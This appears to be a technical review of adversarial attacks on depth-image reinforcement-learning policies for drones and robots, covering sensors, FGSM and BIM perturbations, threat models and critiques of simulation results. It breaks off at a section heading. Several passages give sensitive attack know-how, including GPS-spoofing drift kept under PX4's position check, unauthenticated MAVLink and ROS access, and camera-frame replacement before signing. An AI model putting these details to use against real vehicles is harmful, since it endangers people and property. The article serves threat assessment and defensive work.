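# Adversarial attacks on depth-image reinforcement learning policies and their practicality on real vehicles

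## Depth cameras, learned controllers and adversarial perturbations

Some drones and ground robots steer using depth images, in which each pixel holds the distance to the nearest surface in that direction. A trained neural network, called a policy, takes the image and the direction and distance of a goal, and returns a motion command many times a second. One common way to train the policy is deep reinforcement learning (DRL), in which the network controls a simulated vehicle over many runs and a training algorithm adjusts it to increase a numerical reward.

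An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, calculated to make a network give a wrong output. In a depth image, it is a pattern of errors in distance, usually small, meant to send the vehicle into an obstacle or away from its goal. Researchers first found such perturbations for networks that label photographs, and extended them to policies in 2017. Paint on a wall directly changes a photograph of the wall, but a depth pixel is calculated from a measurement, and whether paint, light or anything else outside the vehicle can change it depends on the kind of sensor.

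### How a sensor produces a depth image

*Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications* (Rustler, Volprecht and Hoffmann, 2025) compares four cameras chosen to represent current practice after an informal survey of papers and colleagues. All four are stereo cameras, and they cost between $314 and $449. Their ideal ranges run from 0.3–3 metres for the Intel RealSense D435 to 0.3–20 metres for the StereoLabs ZED 2.

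A stereo camera consists of two cameras fixed side by side at a known distance, the baseline. A point on a chair leg lands in a slightly different column of each image, and the difference between the columns, counted in pixels, is the disparity. Near points have a large disparity and far points a small one. A matching algorithm takes a patch of the left image, searches the same row of the right image for the patch that resembles it most, and converts the disparity into depth. Keselman, Woodfill and colleagues (2017), in *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras*, give the relation:

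z = f · b / disparity

Here z is the depth in metres, f the focal length in pixels and b the baseline in metres. *Why Having 10,000 Parameters in Your Camera Model is Better Than Twelve* (2019) gives b = 0.05 m and f = 650 pixels as rough values for the D435, so a disparity of 13 pixels means a depth of 650 × 0.05 / 13 = 2.5 m.

Stereo matching needs texture. On a blank white wall, every patch resembles its neighbours, and the camera usually returns no depth. Active stereo cameras add texture by projecting a dense pattern of infrared dots onto the scene. The D435 does this, but the ZED 2 does not. Some gaps can remain even with a projector. Keselman and colleagues describe how the chip in the older RealSense R200 discards doubtful matches and leaves those pixels empty.

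Structured-light cameras replace one of the two cameras with a projector. The projected pattern is known in advance, so the camera's processor can find each piece of it in the image and triangulate from how far the piece has shifted. The arithmetic is the same as for stereo, as *Noise in Structured-Light Stereo Depth Cameras* (2015) shows for Microsoft's Kinect, where b is the 75 mm between projector and camera. Some models project one fixed pattern and need only one image per measurement. Others project a sequence of patterns, which improves accuracy but works less well on a moving robot, according to *Sensors for Mobile Robots* (Andreasson, Grisetti and colleagues, 2022).

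Time-of-flight cameras send out light and time its return, so they need no matching. Depth equals the speed of light times the round-trip time, divided by two (*Commodity RGB-D Sensors*, 2019), so light from a wall 2.5 m away returns after about 17 nanoseconds. Pulsed cameras measure that delay directly. Continuous-wave cameras emit light whose brightness rises and falls steadily, and infer the delay from the phase difference between outgoing and returning light. *An Overview of Depth Cameras and Range Scanners Based on Time-of-Flight Technologies* (Horaud, Hansard and colleagues, 2020) uses this distinction to organise the whole field.

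Lidar uses the same timing principle as a time-of-flight camera, but it typically sweeps narrow laser beams across the scene instead of lighting all of it at once. Its output is a point cloud, a list of 3D positions, which has to be converted into an image before an image network can use it. Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022) did this for a simulated drone in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They computed each point's distance from the drone, projected the points onto a flat image, used the distances as pixel values and filled the gaps by interpolation.

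Papers on learned navigation tend to call both depth maps and range images "depth images", which can cause confusion. Strictly, a depth map holds distance along the camera's forward axis, while a range image holds straight-line distance. At the side edge of the D435's 87-degree view, a surface 2.5 m away in a straight line has a depth of only about 1.8 m.

Raw depth images are usually processed before they reach the policy. *DeRep* (Jin and Shimada, 2026), a quadrotor system, uses images of 60 × 80 pixels, cuts off distances beyond 5 m and rescales the rest to between 0 and 1. Hickling and colleagues use the same 0 to 1 range, but 1 represents 100 m, so the same pixel value can mean very different distances on two vehicles.

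### Why roboticists train on depth

Policies that learn by trial and error are trained in a simulator because the learning involves many collisions. The trained policy then has to work with a real sensor. Simulated colour images differ from real ones in lighting, surface texture and much else, and Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026), in *NavRL++*, cite this mismatch as a reason to give the policy distances, which don't depend on an object's colour, instead of raw camera pixels.

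Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) argued early, in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, that depth carries enough information to navigate by and is abstract enough for a network trained in simulation to work outside. Their drone, trained only on simulated obstacle courses, flew through real forests at average speeds of 3 and 5 metres per second without a crash. They trained it to imitate a planning algorithm instead of using reinforcement learning, but their argument for depth input also applies to reinforcement learning.

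*Robo3R* (2026) directly compares colour and depth images on a robot arm trained on simulated demonstrations to push or pick up a cube. With colour images, the arm succeeded in 3 and 2 of 16 attempts at the two tasks; with depth images, it succeeded in 7 and 5 of 16. Depth did better, as roboticists expect, but still failed more often than not, which *Robo3R* attributes to the difference between perfect simulated depth and noisy real depth. The number of attempts is small, and results from an arm may not apply to drones.

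Developers therefore degrade the simulated images on purpose. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *RAPID*, ran a stereo-matching algorithm inside the simulator to reproduce the errors of a real stereo camera, and Loquercio and colleagues also used stereo matching to make simulated noise more like real noise. *Parkour in the Wild* (2025), on a walking robot, rejects proper simulation of stereo matching as impractical. Instead, it takes the simulator's exact depth, cuts it off at 2 m, adds noise along edges, inserts holes and blurs the result. Both approaches train the policy on flawed images, but not on errors that someone has calculated to mislead it.

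Navigation policies that use depth images can be developed quickly. *Aerial Gym Simulator* (2025) describes one that was trained in 142 minutes and then flew a real drone along a cluttered corridor at up to 2.83 metres per second, despite heavy noise in the depth image.

### What the policy computes

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At step t, the policy π receives an observation oₜ and returns an action aₜ = π(oₜ). The simulator applies the action to the vehicle and returns the next observation and a reward rₜ, a number that scores how good the step was. An episode is a run that lasts until the vehicle reaches the goal, crashes or runs out of time. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximize the average total reward per episode, usually with later rewards discounted slightly.

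The designer specifies the vehicle's task through the reward. Hickling and colleagues gave their drone 5 points for reaching the goal, deducted 2 for a failed run, added a bonus at checkpoints and otherwise rewarded progress toward the goal. Sawant, Zanatta and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements*, also penalised large or abrupt commands. Their episodes last 10 seconds, and a run succeeds if the drone comes within 1 m of the goal.

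Sawant and colleagues also distinguish the observation from the state. The state is everything true about the world, including every obstacle and the drone's exact position, while the observation is what the sensors report. An attack on the pixels of a depth image changes the observation but not the state, so the pillar is still there and the drone can still hit it.

Most of these policies have much the same network inside. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, describe the common pattern:

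1. Convolution layers, which slide small filters over the image to pick out features such as edges, reduce the depth image to a short list of numbers.
2. A concatenation layer joins that list to the vehicle's physical state, chiefly the distance and bearing to the goal.
3. Further layers turn the combined list into a command, typically a speed and a yaw rate (how fast the vehicle turns left or right).

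The image and the goal data enter the network separately because they differ so much in size. If the two numbers describing the goal were mixed with the pixels from the start, they would have little influence on training. In Hickling and colleagues' drone, the image input is five successive depth frames, or 163,840 pixel values, which the network reduces to 48 numbers before combining them with the goal's distance and bearing. The network then outputs a forward speed and a yaw rate of up to 45 degrees per second in either direction.

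Designs vary around this pattern. The policy of Sawant and colleagues also outputs an inclination, so the drone can climb and descend, but never a sideways speed, since sideways motion could carry it into something outside the camera's view. Jin and Shimada train the image-reading part first and freeze it, then train the rest by reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues' software builds a local 3D map from the sensor data and gives the policy 144 distances measured within that map instead of the camera's pixels, so an attacker's false pixel has to survive the mapping before it can affect a command.

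### Adversarial perturbations, from classifiers to policies

Suppose a neural network correctly labels a photograph as a dog. Someone who has the network's weights can compute, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it slightly pushes the output away from "dog". If they shift all the pixels accordingly, each by too little for the eye to notice, the network may well return a different label for what looks like the same photograph. The attacker's limit on the change, per pixel or over the whole image, is called the perturbation budget, written ε.

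Szegedy and colleagues discovered this weakness in image classifiers. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to apply adversarial perturbations to trained policies as they ran. The policies played four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) from small grey images of the screen, and each had been trained with one of three algorithms. Every combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.001 per pixel was often enough to cut the score by half or more.

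A change of 0.001 is smaller than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image, which is about 0.004. An 8-bit camera therefore could not have delivered it, and saving the perturbed screen as an 8-bit file would erase it. It still made the paddle miss the ball in Pong because Huang and colleagues added it after the image had become high-precision numbers in the computer's memory. They also tried concentrating the same total change in a few pixels, which usually reduced the policies' performance more. In Pong, this attack added a fake ball below the real one.

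Those were white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of the policy's weights. Huang and colleagues also tested black-box attacks, made without that knowledge. They computed the perturbation on a policy they had trained themselves and applied it to the target policy. Scores fell less than under white-box attacks, and less still when the two policies had been trained with different algorithms, but they fell substantially in most games. The 2017 work included no physical attacks, only a conjecture that paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy.

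Attacking a policy nevertheless differs from attacking a classifier, which gives each photograph one label that is either right or wrong. A policy's command moves the vehicle a little, the sensor takes a new image from the new position, and the policy uses that image to choose the next command. This closed loop allows the vehicle to recover from a bad command. Suppose the drone in Hickling and colleagues' study receives ten commands a second. If an attack changes one command from full left to full right, the drone ends up 9 degrees off its intended heading, and the policy can correct the error using the next clean image. In their simulations, the drone recovered from a single attacked step and continued to the goal, so they attacked five steps in a row.

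How well the control loop can recover from errors depends on the vehicle's speed and its clearance from obstacles. When Loquercio and colleagues flew their drone at 10 metres per second, or a metre every tenth of a second, it failed in 40% of runs without any attack. Most of those failures happened near openings less than a metre wide, where one wrong action meant a crash.

The other inputs also help the drone recover. If false pixels turn it away from its goal, the bearing to the goal grows, which shifts the command back toward it. Even when the image is badly garbled, the network still outputs a speed and yaw rate within the permitted range, and these may by luck be close to the right ones. A changed command is therefore weak evidence of damage, and a test has to follow the vehicle to the end of the episode. The attacker can also choose when to attack, which isn't possible with a single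 photograph. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) explores using the policy's value function, its learned estimate of the reward still to come, to choose those moments.

Attacks on depth images succeed in simulation. Hickling and colleagues used them to make their drone fail most of its runs over a course it usually completed. Critics doubt that anyone could do this to a real vehicle. Jung and colleagues argue that the attacker would have to make subtle, precise changes to a very large number of individual pixels.

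## Settling which inputs an attacker can reach

That objection applies to an attacker outside the vehicle. Someone whose code already runs on the drone's computer can set every pixel to any value, but they may also be able to take over the motors. Judging the risk to a given vehicle therefore starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack it and how they would get in. For a depth-image policy, the threat model has to cover the attacker's aim (a crash, or just a failed mission), the inputs they can reach, what they know, and how well they control what the policy receives.

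An attacker may need more than the policy's weights. To calculate a perturbation for a particular frame, the attacker must have that frame and finish the calculation before the vehicle has moved on. If the policy issues ten commands a second, that leaves at most a tenth of a second. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern added to every frame, so the attacker can prepare it in advance.

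*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, drones and ground robots, rates an attacker's control on two scales that also work for depth images. Precision is low if the attacker can't control the error they cause, medium if they can aim it but with considerable uncertainty, and high if they can set it reliably. Continuity is low if the attack works for a single frame, medium if it affects several frames but may not succeed consistently, and high if it works on every frame. An attack that succeeds on fewer than 90% of frames is rated medium at best. Continuity matters a great deal for a policy in closed loop, since attacking a single step had little effect on Hickling and colleagues' drone.

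### Software between the sensor and the policy

A depth image passes through several programs on its way to the policy. Many robots move the image between programs using the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of tools and libraries that lets one program publish messages, such as images or speed commands, and others subscribe to them.

The designers of the original ROS deliberately left security out, so any program that could connect could read and send messages. In *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018) scanned the public internet three times in the winter of 2017–18. Each scan found between 102 and 144 machines running ROS. Message names suggested that 9 to 13 of them had a physical depth camera. Two of the exposed robots, including a drone, turned out to be the team's own. With the owners' consent, the team also read the camera of a robot at a US university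 and moved the robot.

ROS 2, the successor to ROS 1, can authenticate and encrypt messages but doesn't do so by default. *RIPA* (2026) describes how false lidar messages, sent over an unsecured ROS 2 network in simulation, affected robots controlled by language models. Turning on authentication closes that route. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites the security firm Alias Robotics, which counted more than 643 publicly reachable DDS services in 34 countries. DDS is the messaging layer beneath ROS 2, but other industries use it too, so it's unclear how many of those services belong to robots.

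Authentication doesn't help if the attacker changes the data before it is signed. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on a real robot arm with ROS 2's security features turned on. The attacker had code running on the robot's computer with ordinary user privileges, for example inside a downloaded software package. The code replaced camera frames, joint readings and commands to the arm before the robot's software signed them. In all 100 trials, the arm carried out the attacker's movements while the operator's display showed the normal task.

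The replacement added only 2 or 3 milliseconds of variation to the timing of the messages, so the tenth-of-a-second deadline may not be much of an obstacle to an attacker already inside the system. An attacker could plausibly get inside, too. Shen and colleagues counted about 4,400 ready-made ROS software bundles from outside the major verified publishers, downloaded a total of 7.6 million times. They suggest that robot builders install a lot of code from strangers, not that any of these bundles are malicious.

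DeMarinis et al. and Shen et al. each gained access to both the camera and the motors. An attacker with both has little reason to calculate a perturbation and hope that the policy reacts badly, because they can command a turn directly.

Drones often have a similar opening in MAVLink, the protocol that ground stations and onboard computers use to send commands to PX4, a popular open-source autopilot. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, MAVLink doesn't require authentication by default, so anyone who can reach the link can send any message. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. PX4 supports message signing, which makes it reject unsigned messages, and an assessor who finds signing turned off should address that before considering attacks on the depth images. The assessor should give the drone's radio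 link the same priority. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which weak Wi-Fi encryption let an attacker inject control commands into a drone.

### When rewriting pixels would still make sense

Pixel attacks matter most when the attacker can reach the image but not the motor commands. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes hardware that sits on the link between an image sensor and the processor and substitutes a fabricated video, which the processor accepts as genuine. The main example is a smartphone, and the attacker needs physical access to the device. A depth camera with an unauthenticated link would presumably have the same weakness, and tampering with that link would let the attacker control the pixels but not the motors.

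An attacker might also choose to perturb the depth image because the command path is well protected. Suppose the autopilot accepts only signed commands from the policy's computer and caps speed and turn rate. It rejects a forged command because the signature check fails. But a perturbed depth image makes the genuine policy issue a bad command that is properly signed and within the caps, so the autopilot carries it out.

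Attackers may also want to avoid blame. Shen and colleagues' attacker replaced the camera frames to hide what the arm was doing. After a crash caused by altered pixels, the command log would contain only the policy's own commands. Since these policies sometimes crash without an attack, an investigator could easily attribute the crash to a bad policy.

An attacker can even alter the image after it reaches the chip that runs the network. In *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021) simulated a chip on which malicious code or circuitry adds a universal perturbation to each image during processing. They tested image classifiers and did not build the chip. A detector that inspects images on arrival would miss this attack because the images are still clean at that point.

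### Signals and objects outside the vehicle

An attacker without access to the vehicle's hardware or software has to change what the sensor measures. They can send it false signals, such as strong light aimed at a camera or laser pulses timed to imitate a lidar's returns. They need a line of sight and knowledge of the sensor, and they must keep aiming at it while the vehicle moves. To calculate which false distances would do the most damage, they would also need the policy or a good approximation of it.

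Physical attacks give much coarser control over the input than software attacks do. Zhang and colleagues rate strong-light attacks on cameras that estimate depth as medium for both precision and continuity, although the errors can be large. Lidar attackers can inject only a limited number of false points within a narrow angle, and newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses to make them harder to imitate. False objects less than 5 m away are especially difficult to create, but a policy like Jin and Shimada's cuts off its depth image at 5 m, so only false objects within that range can affect it.

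Placing an object in the scene needs less equipment. The attacker needs access to somewhere the vehicle will pass and a rough idea of its route. With the policy's weights, they could design the object's shape beforehand, testing it in a simulator from many distances and angles. The object stays the same while the vehicle's view of it changes, so a shape that produces the desired pixels from 4 m may not do so from 2 m. The attacker can choose roughly where in the image the change appears but has little control over any single pixel.

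A depth sensor reads an ordinary box correctly, so an attack that places an object in the scene works only if the policy responds badly to a true measurement or the object has a surface that the sensor misreads. A policy that crashes into an ordinary box has a problem even if nobody put the box there on purpose.

Other sensors can undo either kind of attack. If false signals erase a pillar from the lidar's output, a camera may still detect it. Zhang and colleagues tabulated 59 attacks on object detection or localisation (working out the vehicle's position), but researchers had tested only 4 of them on a system that combined several sensors.

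These findings carry over imperfectly to depth-image policies. The survey assumes a vehicle with separate programs for detecting objects, tracking them and planning a path, and it excludes networks that go straight from sensor data to commands. A tracker can ignore an object that appears in one frame and vanishes in the next. Most depth-image policies have no tracker, and some vehicles have no second sensor facing the same way, so an attack that a self-driving car would filter out might succeed. But most of these policies also lack an object detector, so an attack designed to make a detector miss a car may not affect them.

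### The training process

An attacker can also act before the vehicle moves, by changing what the policy learns. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to do this, including supplying false training data, altering rewards and tampering with add-ons to a trained network. The survey focuses on robots that predict the future before acting, but developers of simpler policies rely on much the same supply chain.

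Such an attacker might plant a backdoor, a behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off later. The backdoor can survive training and ordinary testing because the policy behaves normally until the trigger appears. In flight, the attacker only needs a trigger that the sensor picks up well enough for the policy to react, and doesn't need fine control over the pixels.

A depth-image policy trained entirely in simulation is probably less exposed to this than a network trained on web data, because it uses no large outside dataset that an attacker could contaminate. An attacker could still tamper with the simulator, the training code or any ready-made network components at their source. Another team could easily reuse a separately trained image-processing component like Jin and Shimada's, and would then inherit anything malicious hidden in it.

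### The practicality objection

Jung and colleagues object that an attack on depth images needs subtle, precise changes to a great many pixels. They give this as a reason for not attacking depth images in a paper about a different attack. In their conclusion, they say that adversarial attacks still struggle with physically injecting subtle noise into a sensor.

This objection is serious when the attacker can use only light or objects, because neither allows anything close to separate control of each pixel. It does not apply to an attacker who can rewrite the image in memory, and it barely applies to one who planted a backdoor during training. It also assumes that an attack has to be subtle, but subtlety matters less if nobody is looking at the depth image.

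Jung and colleagues tested whether an attacker could do better by falsifying the drone's position. They didn't attack any depth images, so their experiments don't test the objection.

### False positions instead of false pixels

A drone computes the distance and bearing to its goal from its own position, which outdoors usually comes from GPS. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and Sharifi and colleagues note that most small drones navigate between waypoints by GPS alone. An attacker who transmits convincing false signals can therefore change the goal data without altering the image.

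Jung and colleagues expected this to work well because the goal's distance and bearing enter the network late, which gives them a relatively large influence on the command. The network also handles avoiding obstacles and reaching the goal together, so changing the goal direction can change the command even when the obstacles in view stay the same and one is very close.

They targeted a policy trained with TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous commands such as speed and yaw. The policy controlled a drone in the AirSim simulator and received a depth image and goal data every 0.1 seconds.

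They first tried an unconstrained attacker, who can feed the policy any position. At each step, the attacker tries possible false positions, computes the goal distance and bearing each would produce, and checks what the policy would do. If one would steer the drone into an obstacle, the attacker sends that position. In the simulation, the attacked drone crashed, while the same drone without the attack reached its goal.

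This attacker needs the policy's weights, the drone's position and its current depth image. Jung and colleagues suggest that the attacker could estimate the image from the drone's position and orientation, but they concede that the conditions are as demanding as those of an ordinary adversarial attack. A real autopilot would probably also reject a sudden jump in position.

The constrained attacker has to get past that check. PX4 continually predicts where the drone should be and compares the prediction with each new GPS position. The documentation of PX4 defines a test ratio, which for horizontal position amounts to:

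test ratio = largest horizontal difference between predicted and measured position / largest difference allowed

PX4 ignores the measurement if the ratio is above 1, and moves its estimate part of the way toward the measurement if the ratio is below 1. This check catches jumps well but slow drift poorly, because each false position it accepts also shifts the prediction that PX4 compares with the next measurement. Jung and colleagues report that a false position could drift steadily while the ratio stayed below 0.2.

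They give two figures for the speed of that drift. One passage has the attacker changing latitude and longitude by 0.00003 degrees over 30 GPS samples, and another has 0.0003 degrees. PX4 receives about ten samples a second, so 30 samples take 3 seconds, and a degree of latitude is about 111 km. The smaller figure works out as:

0.00003 × 111,000 m ≈ 3.3 m in 3 s, or about 0.1 m per 0.1 s

The smaller figure matches the rate of 0.1 m per 0.1 s that they use everywhere else. The larger figure would mean about 11 metres per second, which is ten times too fast. Their measurements also support the smaller figure. Over 35 seconds, PX4's estimate moved about 0.00035 degrees, or 39 m, away from the true position, which is about 1.1 metres per second.

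A drone flying at 5 metres per second takes 20 seconds to reach an obstacle 100 metres away. With an error that grows by 1 metre per second, its position estimate would be off by 20 metres by then.

Jung and colleagues then applied this drift to the TD3 policy, with an obstacle 100 m ahead of the drone and the goal beyond it, 150 m away. The attacker made the position error grow steadily in one direction to draw the drone toward the obstacle, instead of choosing a new false position for every image. The drone crashed both when the goal was directly behind the obstacle and when it was 30 m to the side. The depth images were correct throughout, so an accurate view of the obstacle was not enough to make the policy avoid it in these flights.

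How far this applies to a real drone is less certain. Jung and colleagues measured the drift on PX4 in one simulator, then imposed it on the policy's inputs in another, so the two halves of the experiment never ran together. They inserted the false positions through the software connection between the simulated GPS sensor and PX4, so they did not have to forge a radio signal. They show individual flight paths but give no crash rate.

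The attacker also has to know the drone's exact position throughout, either from radar or from watching it. Jung and colleagues describe this as the only knowledge required, but their method also uses the positions of the obstacle and the drone's destination. The destination may be hard to guess from the ground.

Real GPS attacks are also less precise than the simulated ones, which used steps of 0.1 m. Zhang and colleagues put the precision of real attacks at around a metre in many cases. This may not matter much for an attack that relies on many metres of accumulated error, provided the signal still passes the autopilot's check. Combining GPS with other position sources, such as lidar or cameras, would make the drift harder to sustain.

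PX4's current settings offer some protection. By default, PX4 treats GPS as generally reliable. If GPS disagrees with PX4's estimate for long enough and there is no other source of position, PX4 resets the estimate to match GPS. An optional dead-reckoning mode avoids these resets as long as the drone has another source of position or velocity, such as a camera that tracks the ground. Both modes rely on the false data failing a check, so a drift that stays well below that check's limit could probably get past either. The PX4 forum thread *GPS jamming and spoofing* mentions two more optional checks, one for spoofing and one for jamming, but its participants had trouble finding documentation for them.

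On a drone that navigates outdoors by GPS, the GPS signal may be easier to attack than the depth image. A warehouse robot that gets its position from wheel sensors and a map doesn't have this weakness, so its owner has more reason to think about who can walk in and leave something in an aisle.

### Filling in the threat model for one vehicle

The table below lists the entry points. Its last column is blank, to be filled in for the vehicle under assessment. "High", "medium" and "low" refer to precision, as Zhang and colleagues use the term. If it's unknown whether an attacker can get in through an entry point, it's safer to assume they can until someone has checked.

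| Entry point | What the attacker needs | Control over the depth image | Question to settle | This vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software or network on the vehicle | Code on the computer, or an open network; policy weights or a substitute policy to calculate a perturbation | High, on every frame | Could the same attacker send commands directly? | |
| Camera link or AI chip | Physical access, or tampered hardware or code | High, on every frame | Does anything verify the image after it leaves the sensor? | |
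| Signals sent to the depth sensor | Line of sight; knowledge of the sensor | Low to medium | Does a second sensor cover the same view? | |
| False GPS signals | Radio range; positions of the drone, obstacle and goal | None; changes the goal's distance and bearing | Does the goal data depend on GPS alone? | |
| Objects in the scene | Access to the route | Low to medium | Who can leave things along the route? | |
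| Training process | Access to the simulator, data, code or weights | Only enough to show a trigger | Where did each part of the policy come from? | |

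## Measuring the damage in simulation

An attacker who can change the depth image but not the motor commands still has to find a change that does harm. A simulator can measure that harm by running the same course hundreds of times with and without the attack. Most of the measurements for depth images come from two studies, one of a drone and one of indoor robots. Both report steep falls in performance, but neither includes a comparison that would separate the effect of the calculated pattern from the effect of disturbing the image at all.

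### From a gradient to a perturbation

The drone study uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers. The method needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. It also needs the gradient of that loss, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as the pixel's value rises. Attackers compute the gradient by backpropagation, the procedure that developers use to train the network. In training the weights change and the images stay fixed; here it is the other way round. The perturbed image is:

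x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, θ the network's weights, y the correct output, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel moves up or down by ε. For example, if three pixels have gradients of 0.2, −0.05 and 0.01 and ε is 0.004, FGSM lowers the second pixel by 0.004 and raises the other two by the same amount. The loss rises by about 0.004 × (0.2 + 0.05 + 0.01), or 0.001. Random changes of the same size would raise the loss at some pixels and lower it at others, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that these effects cancel on average.

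A single step relies on the gradient at the original image. Once the pixels have moved, the gradient is different, and a pixel that needed to go up may now need to come down. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient at each one. They called this the basic iterative method (BIM):

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₙ, y)) }

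The step size is α. Clip limits each pixel's total change to the budget, ε, and keeps its value within the valid range. On photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1, and their rule for choosing the number of steps gives 20 for a budget of 16. BIM misled the classifier more often than FGSM at most of the budgets they tried, and it damaged the picture less visibly.

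Hickling and colleagues print a version of BIM without clipping. Each pass adds a full ε to the previous result, so ε is the step size, not the total budget. They chose 20 iterations with an ε of 1. The unit is presumably 1/255 of the pixel range, because they also explain that an ε of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 would turn the image into static. A pixel whose gradient kept the same sign throughout could therefore move by 20/255 of the range, which is nearly 8 m on their drone's 100 m scale. Reading ε as the budget could understate the perturbation by a factor of up to 20.

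The attacker also has to choose a loss, because there is no label for the correct command. They can use the policy's own clean command as y and push the output away from it, or use a harmful command as y and pull the output toward it, which needs a minus sign in the formula. Hickling and colleagues' pseudocode sets a target command but uses the plus sign, so anyone who repeats their test has to decide which attack they intended.

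### A drone policy in AirSim

Hickling and colleagues trained their drone with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that trains two networks together: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates the total reward that will follow a command. Training adjusts the actor toward commands with higher estimates. The drone had to fly past obstacles to a goal 20 m ahead and 5 m to one side, and it flew at its top speed of 1.5 m/s almost all the way.

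They first attacked individual inputs and measured only the effect on the turn command. An attack succeeded if it changed the yaw rate by at least 30 degrees per second, a third of the range from full left to full right. FGSM with a small ε had too little effect. Increasing the iterations from 1 to 10 or 20 improved the success rate by 15–18%. Attacks worked best at an ε of 5, where the distortion is easy to see, and less well at larger values. The paper gives the maximum success rate as 61.1% in one place and 68% in another.

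Hickling and colleagues attribute the stronger attack's worse results partly to luck, since a command computed from a badly garbled image can happen to be close to the original one. If the damage made the yaw command completely random, the success rate would depend on the clean command. When the clean command was to fly straight, anything within 30 degrees per second on either side would count as a failed attack, which covers two-thirds of the possible commands. When it was a full turn, failures would cover one-third. Random commands would therefore succeed between 33% and 67% of the time, and the reported ceiling is near the top of that range.

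A 61% success rate at a large ε is weak evidence that the attacker can steer the drone, because random commands could also explain it. That explanation is much less likely at the small ε eventually chosen, where the image still looks almost normal. Testing random noise of the same size would have settled the matter, but the experiments did not include this test.

They then placed the drone at five distances from an obstacle, with the goal at seven different bearings, and recorded how much the attack changed the yaw rate. The figures below are for an ε of 1 and 20 iterations.

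| Distance to obstacle | Change in yaw rate, goal at −30° or −20° | Change in yaw rate, goal from −10° to 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 0 | 61.5–63.0°/s |
| 2.0 m | 52.8–53.4°/s | 53.1–53.4°/s |
| 2.5 m | 28.8–30.3°/s | 26.7–32.4°/s |
| 3.0 m | 24.6–24.9°/s | 21.0–26.4°/s |

The effect mostly grows as the drone approaches from 3 m to 1.5 m, because the drone turns harder and the attack has a bigger turn to cancel. At 1 m the effect disappears at every attack strength tested. Hickling and colleagues suggest that an obstacle filling the whole image leaves no edges for the perturbation to exploit. At 3 m, every change falls short of the 30 degrees per second that counted as success in the earlier test. Oddly, they also report that with only five iterations every nonzero value passed that threshold, which would make the weaker attack more effective at that distance.

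At 1.5 m/s, the drone covers the stretch from 2.5 m to 1 m in one second. The attack is much less effective if the attacker misses that second.

To see how often these changed commands led to failure, Hickling and colleagues launched their five-step attacks at random moments while the drone flew a validation course. The drone completed the course 35% of the time.

A five-step attack took up a sizeable part of a flight. Training episodes averaged only 16 steps (24,012 steps over 1,500 episodes), and in the one validation flight the paper plots, the drone was still getting round an obstacle at step 33. The effect of the attack depends heavily on the length of a step in seconds, which the paper doesn't give. With the yaw rate wrong by 60 degrees per second, five steps of a tenth of a second turn the drone 30 degrees off its heading, and five steps of half a second turn it 150 degrees off. The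 paper also doesn't give the number of flights or state whether a flight could include more than one attack.

### The 97% baseline

The abstract describes a fall from 97% to 35%, but those two figures come from different control systems. The drone that completed 97% of its runs had an artificial potential field, a layer of code that adds its own turn to the policy's command when an obstacle is near. This layer used the known layout of the course, not the depth image, to locate obstacles. Hickling and colleagues note that a drone in an unknown area would need a vision system to do this.

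They switched the layer off during the attack, to represent a drone that could no longer identify obstacles. Without the layer, and without any attack, the completion rate was 80%. The like-for-like fall is therefore:

80% − 35% = 45 percentage points, and 45 / 80 = 56%

Of the 62 points between 97% and 35%, 17 come from switching off the safety layer, not from the perturbation. The remaining drop, from 80% to 35%, is presumably the source of the 56% reduction in the paper's conclusions.

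Even the 80% completion rate may not be an exact comparison for the attacked agent. The results table lists it under an agent trained without the layer, while the attacked agent seems to have been trained with it. The text could also describe a single agent with the layer turned on and off. If there were two agents, the attacked agent's normal completion rate without the layer is unknown.

A simulated test can reasonably switch off the vehicle's safety layer as a worst case if that layer reads the same depth image as the policy, because one attack may defeat both. If the layer has its own sonar or lidar, it should stay on, because an attack on the depth image wouldn't affect it.

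### One pattern for every frame

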